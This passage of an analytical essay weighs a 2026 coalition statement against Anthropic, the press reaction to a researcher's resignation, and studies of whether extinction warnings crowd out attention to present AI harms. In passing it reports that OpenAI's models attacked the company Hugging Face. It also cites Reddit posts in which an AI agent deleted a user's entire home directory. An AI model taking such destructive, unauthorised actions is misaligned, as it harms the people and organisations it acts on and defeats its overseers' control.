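| "races to build it first" | Anthropic is building something that could kill everyone | Anthropic doesn't believe its own warnings, or wants to be the only owner |
| "safety branding" | The company is less safe than it looks | The company sells its products by frightening people |
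| "self-serving regulation" | It weakens bills that would restrain it | It supports rules that would keep smaller rivals out |
| "amass power" | It is gathering power that it will then lose to its machines | It wants a few closed models to dominate the market |

In July, Soares had complained that "emerging risks" in the employees' statement meant one thing to the public and another to the signatories. He signed this later statement anyway. The day after its release, he published his own account of the problem, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, under his online name, So8res (2026). His concern there is extinction, a word the statement doesn't contain.

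#### The three charges

Constantin lists three charges from the centre's announcement. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as one of the company's main advantages.

A company can warn that AI is dangerous and still build it without contradicting itself. Soares says leaders of AI companies usually argue that they can't stop the race but can take part more safely than their competitors. A surgeon may likewise believe that an operation is very dangerous and that she is the best person to do it, but she needs the patient's consent. Soares doesn't claim to know whether the leaders' defence is morally adequate. He argues that anyone who relies on it has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that force them to race, and he doesn't think Anthropic has done so. He cites a September interview in which the journalist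 Anderson Cooper asked Amodei, "Do you earnestly believe that AI could kill all humans?" By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

That seems a fair criticism of the interview. But Amodei had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* and published an essay that month urging the whole industry to control its speed, which led to a quarrel with the president. The charge of hypocrisy would be stronger against a company that raced without ever asking for a way to slow down.

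The second charge concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause whether or not anyone else did. The dispute is over whether this was justified. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, Anthropic reasoned that a developer who stopped alone would fall behind others and do little to reduce the overall risk. The centre saw a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further.

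The weakest part of the charge is the claim that Anthropic made the change quietly. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes the researcher Heidy Khlaaf, who called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". Khlaaf disliked the new policy as much as the centre did, but for a different reason. In her view, Anthropic had focused too much on future catastrophes from the beginning and had neglected the harm that existing chatbots cause through ordinary errors. Restoring the promise to pause would satisfy the centre on this point but would not address her complaint.

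The third charge is about lobbying, and here the two halves of the coalition accuse Anthropic of nearly opposite things. The centre says that the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, while accelerationists and their political allies have long said that it lobbies for too many rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused it of trying to bring in AI regulation "through Blue states like California". According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Sacks was referring to Anthropic's opposition to a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and its support for a Californian law that makes large AI companies publish their safety protocols.

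Both accusations have some basis. The Californian law is a real restraint on Anthropic, and a company that only wanted to weaken bills would have fought it. But the draft bill that leaked in October 2026 would have overridden many state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger than a competing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Cimino defended the draft by saying that policymakers had asked to see, in legislative form, the proposals Anthropic had been making publicly for months. This is a better answer to the suspicion of secrecy than to the objection about overriding state laws.

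Three weeks before the statement, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic could be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He praised it for taking stands against its own interests and for its relatively strong safety culture, though he still considered that culture inadequate. Someone who holds that view could agree that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and still prefer it to all its competitors, and the signatories don't name a safer one.

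#### The share offering

If the statement was meant to put investors off, it failed. Anthropic first planned to sell its shares at $70 to $78 each. 凤凰网 reports that investors asked for almost seven times as many shares as were on offer, so the company raised the price to $83 and sold more shares. It took in $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that American share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, values the company at $1.3 trillion.

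The timing was good for publicity because journalists were already writing about Anthropic that week and could easily include a protest in their stories. But it was bad for influencing the sale, because the company fixed its price on the day the statement appeared, after the big investors had placed their orders. The message was also a strange one for shareholders, since someone deciding whether to buy may not be discouraged to hear that a company could be first to build self-improving AI and might become enormously powerful.

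The share price doesn't measure how the other audiences the signatories named, the public and Anthropic's employees, reacted. Staff who joined because they believed the company was unusually careful might take the accusation more seriously than a pension fund would.

### Agreement about an opponent

Support from people who usually disagree ought to make a claim more convincing, because they are unlikely to share the same bias. Their support is most convincing when their reasons are compatible. Suppose that half of a statement's signatories think a company exaggerates the danger of its products to win favourable laws, and the other half think it plays the danger down to sell shares. These views of the danger conflict, so counting the signatories together doesn't strengthen the case for either. Both halves can still vouch that the company's conduct doesn't match its words. The breadth of the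 MisAnthropic coalition is evidence for that narrower claim about Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic is unsafe, since the signatories probably don't agree on what "safe" means.

Some signatories weren't speaking against their own interests, unlike an employee who criticizes the company that pays him. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, now runs another AI company, and Hugging Face benefits when developers prefer open models to closed ones like Anthropic's. That doesn't make them insincere, and most of the professors on the list had nothing obvious to gain.

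Broad coalitions are better at opposing things than at designing them. The signatories of 2025 and 2026 wanted to stop superintelligence, restrictions on open-weight models, or one company's accumulation of power, and people can oppose the same thing for different reasons. A law needs definitions, exemptions and somebody to enforce it, and every choice loses supporters. If Congress took up a bill requiring a licence to train the most capable models, many of the safety advocates who signed the MisAnthropic Statement would support it. Verdon's followers would fight it, and the open-source signatories would want an exemption that the safety advocates would consider a major loophole.

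Narrow alliances don't automatically do better, as Anthropic's difficulty in turning Amodei's essay into policy shows. The endorsers of the Pro-Human Declaration may have found a more practical arrangement, in which a few of them chose one project, the lawsuit, without needing the others to agree.

Attacking a shared opponent can also change that opponent's behaviour in ways that only some of the attackers want. The Center for AI Safety singled out Anthropic because the company's warnings were at odds with its conduct. Anthropic could resolve the inconsistency by slowing down, but it would be far easier to stop giving warnings. Other companies deciding how frankly to discuss the dangers of their products can reason the same way. An accelerationist who signed the statement might be delighted if they all went quiet, but for Soares and Tegmark it would be a serious loss.

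## Which claims about AI get through the press and social media to the public?

Most people who hear about an open letter on AI hear about it from a journalist or a social media post. Editors favour well-known names, new events, quarrels, and sentences short enough for a headline. Platforms rank posts largely by how likely people are to react to them. How well a claim does by these criteria does not show whether it is true.

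### How one resignation became news

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had most of these advantages. Late on 8 September 2026, US time, he posted a thread of seven short messages on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

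The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, had published the story by breakfast time on America's east coast, in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, who was running for the Senate in Michigan, was already commenting on it in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's Associated Press report, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The true number was probably lower, because X counts views and one person can view a post several times. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

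Coxon wasn't famous, and *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) noted that several researchers had already left AI companies with similar warnings. But his employer, Anthropic, was famous, presented itself as the careful AI company, and was about to sell shares to the public. Colleagues still at the company also took his side. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models do what people intend, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

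Nolan mentions a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Those figures were survey averages, with no individual's name or employer attached. When Hubinger later gave roughly the same figure about his own company's technology, CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios all reported it, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

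Timing mattered too. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thought the ground dried out during 2026, as OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face and AI produced mathematical breakthroughs. He added that "fear sells".

A simple model of sharing shows why the state of the ground matters so much. Suppose that each person who sees a post brings in R new viewers on average, by sharing it or by reacting to it so that the platform shows it to others. As long as R is below 1, the total audience is

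first audience × 1 / (1 − R)

Suppose a post has 10,000 initial viewers, and R is the average number of new viewers each viewer brings in. The total audience is 100,000 if R is 0.9 and a million if R is 0.99. If R reaches 1, the post keeps spreading until it runs out of interested people. In this invented example, a 10 per cent rise in people's readiness to share a post can multiply its audience by ten. Coxon's enormous audience is therefore poor evidence that he argued better than the people who resigned before him.

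Journalists also chose which parts of the thread to put in their headlines. Two headlines used "gambling with our lives", and one used "could kill us all". The Straits Times used "They're playing with our lives", which doesn't quite match the thread. Coxon also wrote that he was "optimistic about the potential for coordination" and that recent incidents had made pacing agreements between American companies more viable. None of the four headlines mentioned this, so people who read only the headlines would have learned about the danger and the accusation but not that Coxon thought companies could still act.

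Some people doubted that the story had spread by itself. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) accepted that Coxon's fear of AI was heartfelt, but argued that it began long before he joined either company and that an organised movement had helped him time and promote his announcement. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) described a campaign against people who warn about AI, with long threads "exposing" them and tabloid articles that looked planted. He blamed industry insiders and political groups for amplifying these, but conceded that well-funded groups were also promoting the warnings.

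Both accounts may be right. Organisers can give a post its first readers, but many campaigns have organisers and very few reach 100 million views, so planning can't be the whole explanation. Evidence of planning also doesn't show whether Coxon was right about the danger. In the version Goertzel retells, Coxon left two months before his shares vested, which is some evidence that he meant what he said.

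### What ordinary coverage is about

Extinction did not dominate reporting on AI in the years around the 2023 letters, according to Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language articles about AI published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Paywalls and dead links blocked most of the articles, leaving 42,853. Using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, they classified 16,312 of these as reporting some negative effect of AI and sorted the effects into categories.

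| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article could count in several rows. Existential risk was slightly more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1 per cent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 per cent), and environmental risk was more common on the left. Although both of the well-known 2023 letters fell within the period, extinction appeared in only about one in fourteen of the articles that reported harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested by experiment whether such articles draw attention away from other harms.

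The table leaves out six of the twelve categories that Allaham and colleagues started with, because GPT-4o didn't recognise them reliably enough. One of the six was "structure and power", which covers much of what AI ethics researchers complain about. The count also gives a front-page interview with Geoffrey Hinton the same weight as a paragraph near the end of a business story, though far more people would remember the interview.

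Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, compared 371,312 newspaper articles with 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts, using software that groups words with related meanings into topics. The newspapers wrote relatively more about components of AI systems, such as smart home devices, and the Twitter accounts wrote more about social issues, such as European law. One Twitter topic included "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". The Twitter data end in April 2023, before the extinction statement, and reflect what prominent people and organisations wrote rather than what most users thought.

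Anthis and colleagues also held 57 interviews with AI professionals, in 2021 and 2023, to learn how people make sense of the technology. The interviewees struggled to keep up with the pace of change, explain their work to outsiders, decide who was responsible for AI's effects, and weigh one goal against another. They argued about how developers should build AI, whether it is a tool or more like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development.

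The interviewees' attempts to explain AI to other people show that simplification starts well before a journalist gets involved. One interviewee, Meera, told her family, "I just sell data." That told her relatives she was earning money, which was what they wanted to know, but it didn't explain what the data were for. People who pass on a warning similarly keep the part they think the listener needs, usually in terms the listener already knows, and can easily drop the qualifications. The interviews can't show how common this is among the general public, since everyone interviewed worked in AI.

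### Who gets to speak

Getting published in a newspaper's opinion pages is harder than posting on social media, because an editor has to accept each article. Bruinsma and colleagues used opinion pages to study who was leading the Swedish debate about AI. They searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 opinion articles that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist then read those 74 and judged whether each article's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk.

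Of the 74 articles, 31 were about short-term risks and 11 were about long-term risks. The number of articles rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, mostly because of pieces on short-term risks. Academics wrote 31 of the articles, more than twice as many as politicians. No politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risks. The long-term warnings came mainly from mathematicians, economists and philosophers. One mathematician wrote four of them, so readers could easily have overestimated how many people were giving these warnings.

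Bruinsma and colleagues concluded that an academic elite, rather than a political one, was steering the debate. They measured who wrote the articles, but not the public's attention. Their only measure of politicians' attention was how often politicians wrote for these pages, which would miss a minister who spent all year on AI policy without submitting an article. To show that academics led in the sense used in agenda-setting research, a study would need evidence that politicians or the public took up an issue after academics had written about it.

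Still, the authorship figures are some evidence of who has access to the press. Bruinsma and colleagues suggested that it takes confidence and knowledge to pass "the eye of the editorial needle". A professor's title signals both to an editor, while a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm may know more about its effects but has no such title.

Artists have a similar problem, according to *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025). Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein draw on earlier research to recount how events moved the debate about AI and art. Early experiments prompted speculation about whether machines could be creative, and Christie's sale of an AI-generated portrait in 2018 made authorship a mainstream subject. From 2021, programs that turn text into pictures shifted the argument to jobs and lawsuits. Their own contribution, in the revised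 version of July 2026, was to measure how well the public debate matched what artists thought.

In one study, researchers collected 125 documents from 2013 to 2025, including news articles, podcasts and legal filings, by taking the first page of Google results for a list of searches. Software divided the text into 20 topics. The researchers then turned survey answers from 252 working artists in the United States into 1,259 short statements and matched each statement to the topic closest in meaning. Nearly all of them matched just two topics. Most of the public debate was about matters that the artists' statements didn't address, and dozens of different views about ownership and usefulness ended up in a single topic about whether AI art is authentic.

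The survey's method probably explains part of this result. The survey asked about only five subjects, so the answers were unlikely to cover all 20 topics, and statements written to a fixed template tend to resemble one another. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein controlled for style by comparing the statements with similarly worded sentences from the public documents, and the pattern remained. But this comparison doesn't correct for the narrow range of questions.

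The survey gives better evidence that coverage misrepresents artists. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein cite research in which news stories reduced the subject to a choice between AI as a threat and AI as a tool. Only 104 of the 252 artists, or 41 per cent, took one of those sides. Another 55 thought AI was both a threat to art workers and a positive development. One wanted a new tax on people and companies that use AI trained on an artist's work. An editor who wants a conflict is unlikely to quote someone who partly agrees with both sides, even if that person has the most practical proposal.

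Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein left social media out of the documents they studied, but they cite research on "algorithmic agenda-setting", in which recommendation systems favour whatever keeps people engaged. An artist can post on social media without an editor's permission but still depends on the ranking system to show the post to people, and a careful tax proposal will probably get fewer replies than a declaration of war.

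### What people post when nobody asks them

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), most of them researchers at Google, conducted the largest of these social media studies, *Move Fast and Mend Things*. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out about 575,000 that described harm from AI and sorted them into categories it had built from the posts.

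General frustration with AI products was the most common category, appearing in 45 per cent of posts. Inaccurate or invented answers appeared in 16 per cent and psychological distress in 14 per cent. A post could fall into several categories. Many complaints were specific. Delivery drivers wrote about unpredictable pay, and one user came back to find that an AI agent had deleted their entire home directory. Posts from people grieving a chatbot companion that a company had changed or withdrawn came in bursts. Complaints about the privacy and security of AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, as companies released agents that could act on users' computers.

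Rowe and colleagues' findings don't show that Reddit users are indifferent to extinction. The researchers excluded discussions of hypothetical harms unless the writer expressed something like anxiety or dread, so they left out calm arguments about whether AI might kill everyone. They also chose the 1,000 communities with the most posts about harm, so the sample doesn't show how much of the conversation across Reddit is about AI. In a manual check, about three in ten of the posts their filter accepted didn't describe AI harms. The data end in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's thread.

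The Reddit categories covered most of the risks on a list compiled by experts, but posts about the concentration of power and about AI's use in developing weapons were too rare to get their own categories. The first is among the main worries of AI ethics researchers, and the second is among those of safety advocates. People tend to post about what has happened to them, and few experience a concentration of power in their daily lives.

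Chinese social media posts show a similar pattern. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) covers 595,403 posts, including 152,485 that software classed as being about AI's effects on society. Work, productivity and industrial uses were the largest topic, at 37 per cent. Of the posts about long-term and existential risk, 62 per cent were negative, compared with 83 per cent of those about misinformation and deepfakes. Perhaps the share is lower for long-term and existential risk because some people who discuss it are arguing that the dangers are exaggerated.

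### Which messages move people to act

People who see a message may not act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked Americans which messages about AI were most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, each of 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

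In the simplest way of scoring such a test, a message's score is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

A message shown 1,000 times would score 0.3 if people picked it as the most compelling 400 times and as the least compelling 100 times. In the actual test, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores. Weapons did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. A single unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health.

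Each question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores balance out around zero. One theme must come last even if all six would lead people to protest, or if none would. The test therefore shows that existential risk was less compelling than jobs, but not that it failed to move anyone. It also included only three messages about extinction, a small sample of what a campaigner might say. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the detailed results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

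Saying that a message would make you act is also much easier than acting. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that won the test may be less useful to a campaign than its score suggests. Search data provide some evidence about behaviour, although frightened people might have searched for other terms. Even after the 2023 letters, few people searched for "AI extinction", and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about chatbots and suicide appeared in August 2025.

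Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations. The 1983 film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war, is a difficult case for them because they say it mobilised people over a threat to humanity. They argue that viewers could picture nuclear war because of Hiroshima and their memories of the Second World War. If that is right, a serious AI incident could make extinction messages more persuasive. Their test took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show whether that incident had this effect.

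Trippenbach and colleagues say openly in the paper that they consider extinction a real danger and want public pressure for regulation. They recommend using concerns about jobs and children to attract people and build demand for wider controls. This advice is meant to get people to act, which is a different goal from giving them accurate beliefs.

The aims of informing the public and raising AI's political importance conflict in the case of Adam Raine, a young person whose suicide led to a lawsuit over a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues note that vivid cases like this one lead people to believe such deaths are more common than they may be. Instead of trying to correct that impression, they treat such stories as useful for raising AI's political importance, however common the deaths are. Campaigners also face a practical risk, because parents who join over chatbots may be satisfied with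 an age limit, which would do nothing about AI that improves itself. The test didn't examine whether concern about chatbots would carry over to self-improving AI.

### How worried people are, and how high AI ranks

Americans readily tell pollsters that AI frightens them. SmarterArticles gives the results of a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon's thread. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland).

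| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | How likely people think it is that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | How likely people think it is that AI will escape human control | 63% somewhat or very likely |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern about a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
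| Five-country survey, June 2025 | How AI ranks among important problems | Below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment |

The polls that found 53 and 73 per cent asked about different things, so the rise between them doesn't show that Coxon's resignation had an effect. Somebody can think a plane crash very unlikely and still be concerned about it. To measure the resignation's effect, a pollster would need to ask the same question before and after it. Trippenbach and colleagues compared various polls up to 2025 and found that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60 per cent, with no strong evidence that worry about existential risk was growing. So two and a half years of letters and statements seem to have changed that worry little, though it was already high.

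People can fear AI and still like it. In the YouGov survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and concerned about jobs. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, respondents were much more worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI itself threatening humans, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

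Unlike McCombs and Shaw's question about the government's priorities, none of these questions about worry requires people to choose between issues. A pollster who asks whether someone is concerned about AI has already brought up the subject, and it is easy to say yes. Someone can sincerely fear that AI will end the world and still decide their vote based on rent.

That helps to explain how AI can worry most people and still rank low among their priorities. The five-country survey also found that 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships, so the ranking may count some concern about AI under other issues. Someone who fears that software will take her job may well tell a pollster that the most important problem is unemployment. The ranking also dates from more than a year before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. AI may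 rank higher now, but the September 2026 polls that asked about concern can't show whether it does.

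## Does talk of extinction reduce attention to present harms?

In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes this line. Many AI ethics researchers made the same complaint that year. They alleged attention displacement, meaning that attention to one issue reduces attention to another. Whether this happens is a separate question from whether the danger of extinction is real. Whether or not a warning about extinction is correct, it could leave fewer people working on wrongful arrests or have no effect on that work.

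### How the distraction would work

Few of the people who made this complaint explained how the distraction would happen. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for Noema magazine in July 2023, were an exception. All four are AI researchers, three at universities in Montreal and one at Google. Their argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

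1. Attention and resources are limited. A government passes only so many laws each year, and researchers and funders can't take up every problem.
2. People take cues from one another about what matters, so attention gathers on a few subjects.
3. Extinction is so severe in theory that it attracts a great deal of attention once respected people call it a global priority.
4. Much of that attention would otherwise have gone to present harms.
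5. Rules written to prevent extinction are aimed at hypothetical future systems, so they do little about present harms.

Conclusion: making extinction a global priority leaves people less protected from present harms.

Hilgartner and Bosk's model of limited arenas supports the premise that public attention is scarce. Richards and colleagues wrote that making extinction a priority "necessarily implies" diverting attention from workers, privacy and biased systems, but scarcity alone doesn't imply this, because the attention could come from football or tax policy. Talk of extinction could also bring in readers who had never thought about AI and then take an interest in present harms such as wrongful arrests.

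Richards and colleagues compared AI with asteroids. Governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because an impact is unlikely and the money would do more good elsewhere, for example on clean energy. But asteroids and clean energy have little in common, whereas the same journalists, experts and regulators deal with different AI risks. AI risks therefore compete more directly for a place on the agenda, though interest in one can also spread more easily to another.

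The essay also claims that prioritising extinction may hurt work on known harms, but "the converse is not true". This can't be right about attention, because if a senator's time is scarce, an hour spent on deepfakes is an hour not spent on runaway machines. The claim is more convincing if it is about solutions. Work on preventing AI systems from manipulating people helps now and may help later against a cleverer system, whereas a plan for containing superintelligence does nothing for people whom AI already harms.

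Richards and colleagues objected to ranking extinction from AI with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They did not want research on it to stop, and they conceded that talk of extinction could draw policymakers' attention to AI safety.

### Concern, coverage, money and legislative time

Talk of extinction might displace at least four kinds of attention, some scarcer than others. Public concern is the most elastic, since a person can worry more about both discrimination and extinction at once. News coverage is more limited because a front page has only so much room, but an editor can make space for AI by dropping other subjects. A foundation has a fixed budget for the year, though a new cause can attract new donors. Legislative time is probably the scarcest, because a committee can't spend the same hours on two bills.

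People can also pay less attention to a problem without worrying less about it. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not. So even if a survey finds that people are as worried as ever about biased software, journalists, donors and officials may no longer be working on it.

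### When a smaller share means more articles

Critics often point to a falling share of attention, and their opponents to a rising total. Both can be correct. Suppose that newspapers publish 100 articles about AI in a month, and 60 per cent of them concern present harms. Then a famous letter about extinction appears. The next month there are 200 articles, of which 40 per cent concern present harms:

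before: 100 × 0.60 = 60 articles

after: 200 × 0.40 = 80 articles

Present harms have lost a third of their share, and coverage of them has grown by a third. In general, if the total goes from N₀ to N₁ and the share from s₀ to s₁, the number of articles on present harms falls only when

N₁ × s₁ < N₀ × s₀, or equivalently s₁ / s₀ < N₀ / N₁

When total coverage doubles, coverage of present harms shrinks only if its share falls by more than half, which here means below 30 per cent. If total coverage had grown by only a quarter, a share below 48 per cent would have meant a decline.

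Even this comparison doesn't measure displacement, because AI might have become bigger news without the letter. Suppose newspapers would have published 150 articles without it, with the usual 60 per cent, or 90, on present harms. The letter then reduced coverage of present harms by ten articles, even though there were twenty more than the month before. If newspapers would have published only 100 articles without the letter, it added twenty. Nobody can observe what coverage would have been without the letter, so before-and-after counts are always open to dispute. An experiment can avoid this problem by showing the warnings to some people and not to others.

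### What extinction headlines did to people's opinions

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three such experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024, with 3,000 in each of the first two studies and 4,800 in the third. All were American except for 1,500 British people in the second study, and nobody took part twice.

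Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

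The table gives the effects of the existential headlines. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, about three or four would still fall below 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards to allow for this.

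| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
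| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, although only one of those increases remained statistically significant after the adjustment.

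The exception is a drop of 0.42 in how serious participants in the second study thought the impact of immediate harms would be. It narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and it is the paper's strongest evidence for distraction. But the third study didn't reproduce it. That study was larger, and its participants rated every statement, while those in the second rated only one of each kind. Its effect of +0.11 and unadjusted p-value of 0.45 imply that the true effect plausibly lies between about −0.2 and +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with −0.42. A simple average of the two studies gives a drop of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which may be real but is small.

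In the third study, people in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. This fits the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about jobs and children did much better than messages about extinction. If messages about extinction do little to mobilise the public, they probably don't draw many people away from other causes.

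Hoes had no obvious wish to please AI safety advocates. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a response to the study, quotes a post in which she called their concern "sci-fi doom", and points out that any bias she had would have been against them.

### What a survey can't settle

Participants in these experiments could rate both discrimination and extinction nine out of ten, whereas an editor choosing a lead story has to pick one. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank risks in the first two studies, which forces a choice, but they left the rankings out of the third.

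The experiment also wasn't designed to measure what readers miss when stories about extinction replace other coverage, because the control group saw no headlines. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may run in place of an investigation into biased hiring software, and readers then don't learn what the investigation would have taught them.

Participants also answered alone, soon after reading five headlines once, but Richards and colleagues were worried about people copying one another over months or years, as when a foundation notices what other foundations are funding. The participants had no budgets or committees to run, whereas a grant officer with a million dollars and twenty applicants has to make trade-offs and may respond to other pressures, such as the opinions of a trustee who has just read about Geoffrey Hinton.

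The study is therefore good evidence that warnings about extinction don't make ordinary people care less about present harms, at least in the short run, but it provides very little evidence about institutions. The article's title is broader than this finding. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

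### What happened after the letters of 2023

Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, looked outside the laboratory for evidence that talk of extinction had drawn attention away from present harms. Grunewald considered each kind of evidence weak on its own, and acknowledged working in AI governance and being closer to the safety camp.

The main evidence that policymakers were still paying attention to present harms was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. As evidence against this view, Grunewald noted that three of the four roundtables on risks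 at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

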